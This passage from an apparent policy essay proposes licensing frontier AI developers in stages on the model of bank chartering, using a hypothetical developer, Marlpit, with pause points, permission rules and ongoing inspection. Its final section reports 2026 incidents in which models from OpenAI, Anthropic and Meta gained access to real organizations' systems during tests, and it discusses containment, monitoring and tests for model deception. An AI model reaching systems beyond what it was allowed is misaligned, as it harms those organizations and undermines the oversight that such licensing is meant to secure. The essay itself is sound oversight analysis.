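This would give the agency evidence that the OCC lacks when it inspects a bank with no customers. Before Marlpit trained anything much more capable, officials could see how its staff handled real models and whether its security worked. Similarly, OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations in August to check its safeguards before going ahead with its largest run.

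Inspectors would visit after several small runs. They would carry out the security tests, compare the small models' results with the forecasts and repeat the funding test with current figures. They would also confirm that Marlpit had hired an independent auditor, a check the OCC has made in its preopening examinations of banks. If Marlpit passed, the agency would issue the license and the cloud company would make the full cluster available for the large run.

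The license would require Marlpit to pause at set points during training, such as 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations, to test the unfinished model. Smith likewise proposes evaluations at regular intervals. Marlpit could continue training if the results were within its forecast, and would otherwise have to consult the agency.

A new bank has 18 months to open. An AI forecast would be out of date well before then, so Marlpit might have to submit a new one if it had not started the large run within nine months.

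On these invented facts, the agency could reasonably grant preliminary approval with conditions. Marlpit would have to find another $60 million, hire a head of security, appoint an independent director and account for its spare computing capacity. It would also have to give someone other than the chief executive the authority to stop a training run.

### Changes that need fresh permission

Like a new bank, Marlpit would need permission before it departed significantly from its plan. The agency could publish a list of examples, as the OCC (2003) did for banks:

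| Change | What Marlpit would need | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training run more than 20 percent larger than planned | Permission | The capability forecast no longer applies |
| Different data center | Permission | Inspectors have not tested its security |
| Internet access for a model in training | Permission | It weakens the main means of containment |
| Letting the model do AI research with little supervision | Permission | The company could lose track of what it is building |
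| Publishing the model | Permission | Nobody can recall the copies |
| New controlling investor | Permission | The agency has not examined its record |
| Many more customers than forecast | Notice | The controls may need more staff |
| New price or screen design | Nothing | The risks stay the same |

Banks give 60 days' notice, which would be a long time in this industry. The agency could promise to answer routine requests within ten working days, but it would also need a rule for missed deadlines. Treating silence as approval would let risky changes through if the agency were understaffed, while treating it as refusal would hold up harmless ones. A sensible compromise would let Marlpit go ahead after a missed deadline only with changes it could reverse, so it could expand its sales but not publish the model.

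When a bank proposes a change, the OCC looks mainly at whether the bank could survive if the change went wrong, but for the most serious AI risks, the AI licensing agency would have to consider whether the public could survive the failure.

### Uncertain capabilities and few comparable companies

Licensing in stages is the best reply to the objection that nobody can know a model's capabilities before training. The agency could decide on each stage without knowing the result in advance, by judging from Marlpit's people, tests and controls whether the developer was likely to notice a dangerous result and stop.

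That reply works only if the tests detect the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology says there is still no accepted way to measure the risk that a developer loses control of its model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds limitations in current safety cases about whether a model is deceiving its developers and recommends methods from industries with longer experience with safety-critical systems. Until testing improves, Marlpit's containment and security should count for more than a reassuring test result.

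The agency would also lack the kind of peer data that the OCC used against bunq. It might have figures from five to ten developers, all much larger than Marlpit. If they used between 3 and 15 percent of their computing for monitoring and Marlpit planned to use 4 percent, the comparison would show very little.

The agency could still check Marlpit's forecasts against the performance of its small models, and have testers try to break its security. Neither method needs data from other companies. Over time, the agency could also collect incident reports and test results from every license holder, though it would have to keep each developer's secrets from the others.

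Banks complain about vague standards even though the OCC has many more companies to compare than an AI agency would. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Improve the Bank Charter Application Process* (2025) called on regulators to adopt objective standards for whether a new bank has a reasonable chance of success. An AI agency could set a few objective standards from the start, such as the six-month delay in the funding test.

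### Whether profit matters

The funding test requires only that a developer have enough money to keep its safeguards running and, if necessary, to stop, because a profitable developer can still be dangerous. A nonprofit laboratory with a large donation could pass, and a company with excellent sales forecasts but little cash could fail.

The test would make entry more expensive, though. Marlpit's shutdown reserve alone is $240 million, 10 percent of the money it has raised. The Institute for Security and Technology calls audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for startups entering the frontier. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* makes a similar point about the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring.

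The reserve requirement adds to the objection that licensing harms competition, but that does not justify letting a company start a training run it cannot afford to stop. The agency could reduce the burden by accepting insurance or a guarantee instead of cash. It could also require a smaller reserve until the company had trained its large model, since there would be less to guard before then.

### The incidents of 2026

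In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in which their models gained access to real organizations' systems during tests, eWeek reported. All three were established developers with experienced staff, a lot of money and published safety policies, so an entry license that applied only to newcomers such as Marlpit would not have covered them.

Congress could avoid that gap by requiring every frontier developer to hold a license and giving existing companies a year to apply. These companies would undergo the same inspection as a newcomer. Officials would have much more evidence about them, including finished models and past incidents, but would find it harder to refuse a company that millions of people already relied on. Instead of refusing a license, officials could restrict the company's next training run until it had fixed any problems the inspection found.

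Inspectors might still have missed the weaknesses that led to the incidents, since the developers' own security teams had not fixed them in time. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its incident had shown why it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. An examiner visiting a year earlier might have considered isolation good enough. After that incident, an examiner reviewing Marlpit's application could insist on monitoring as well.

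By Baker Botts' account, the incidents were less severe than the disasters a license is meant to prevent. But they show that a developer's controls can fail after years of successful operation, long after an entry examination. To find such failures, the agency would have to keep inspecting Marlpit after issuing the license and retest its controls whenever its models became much more capable.
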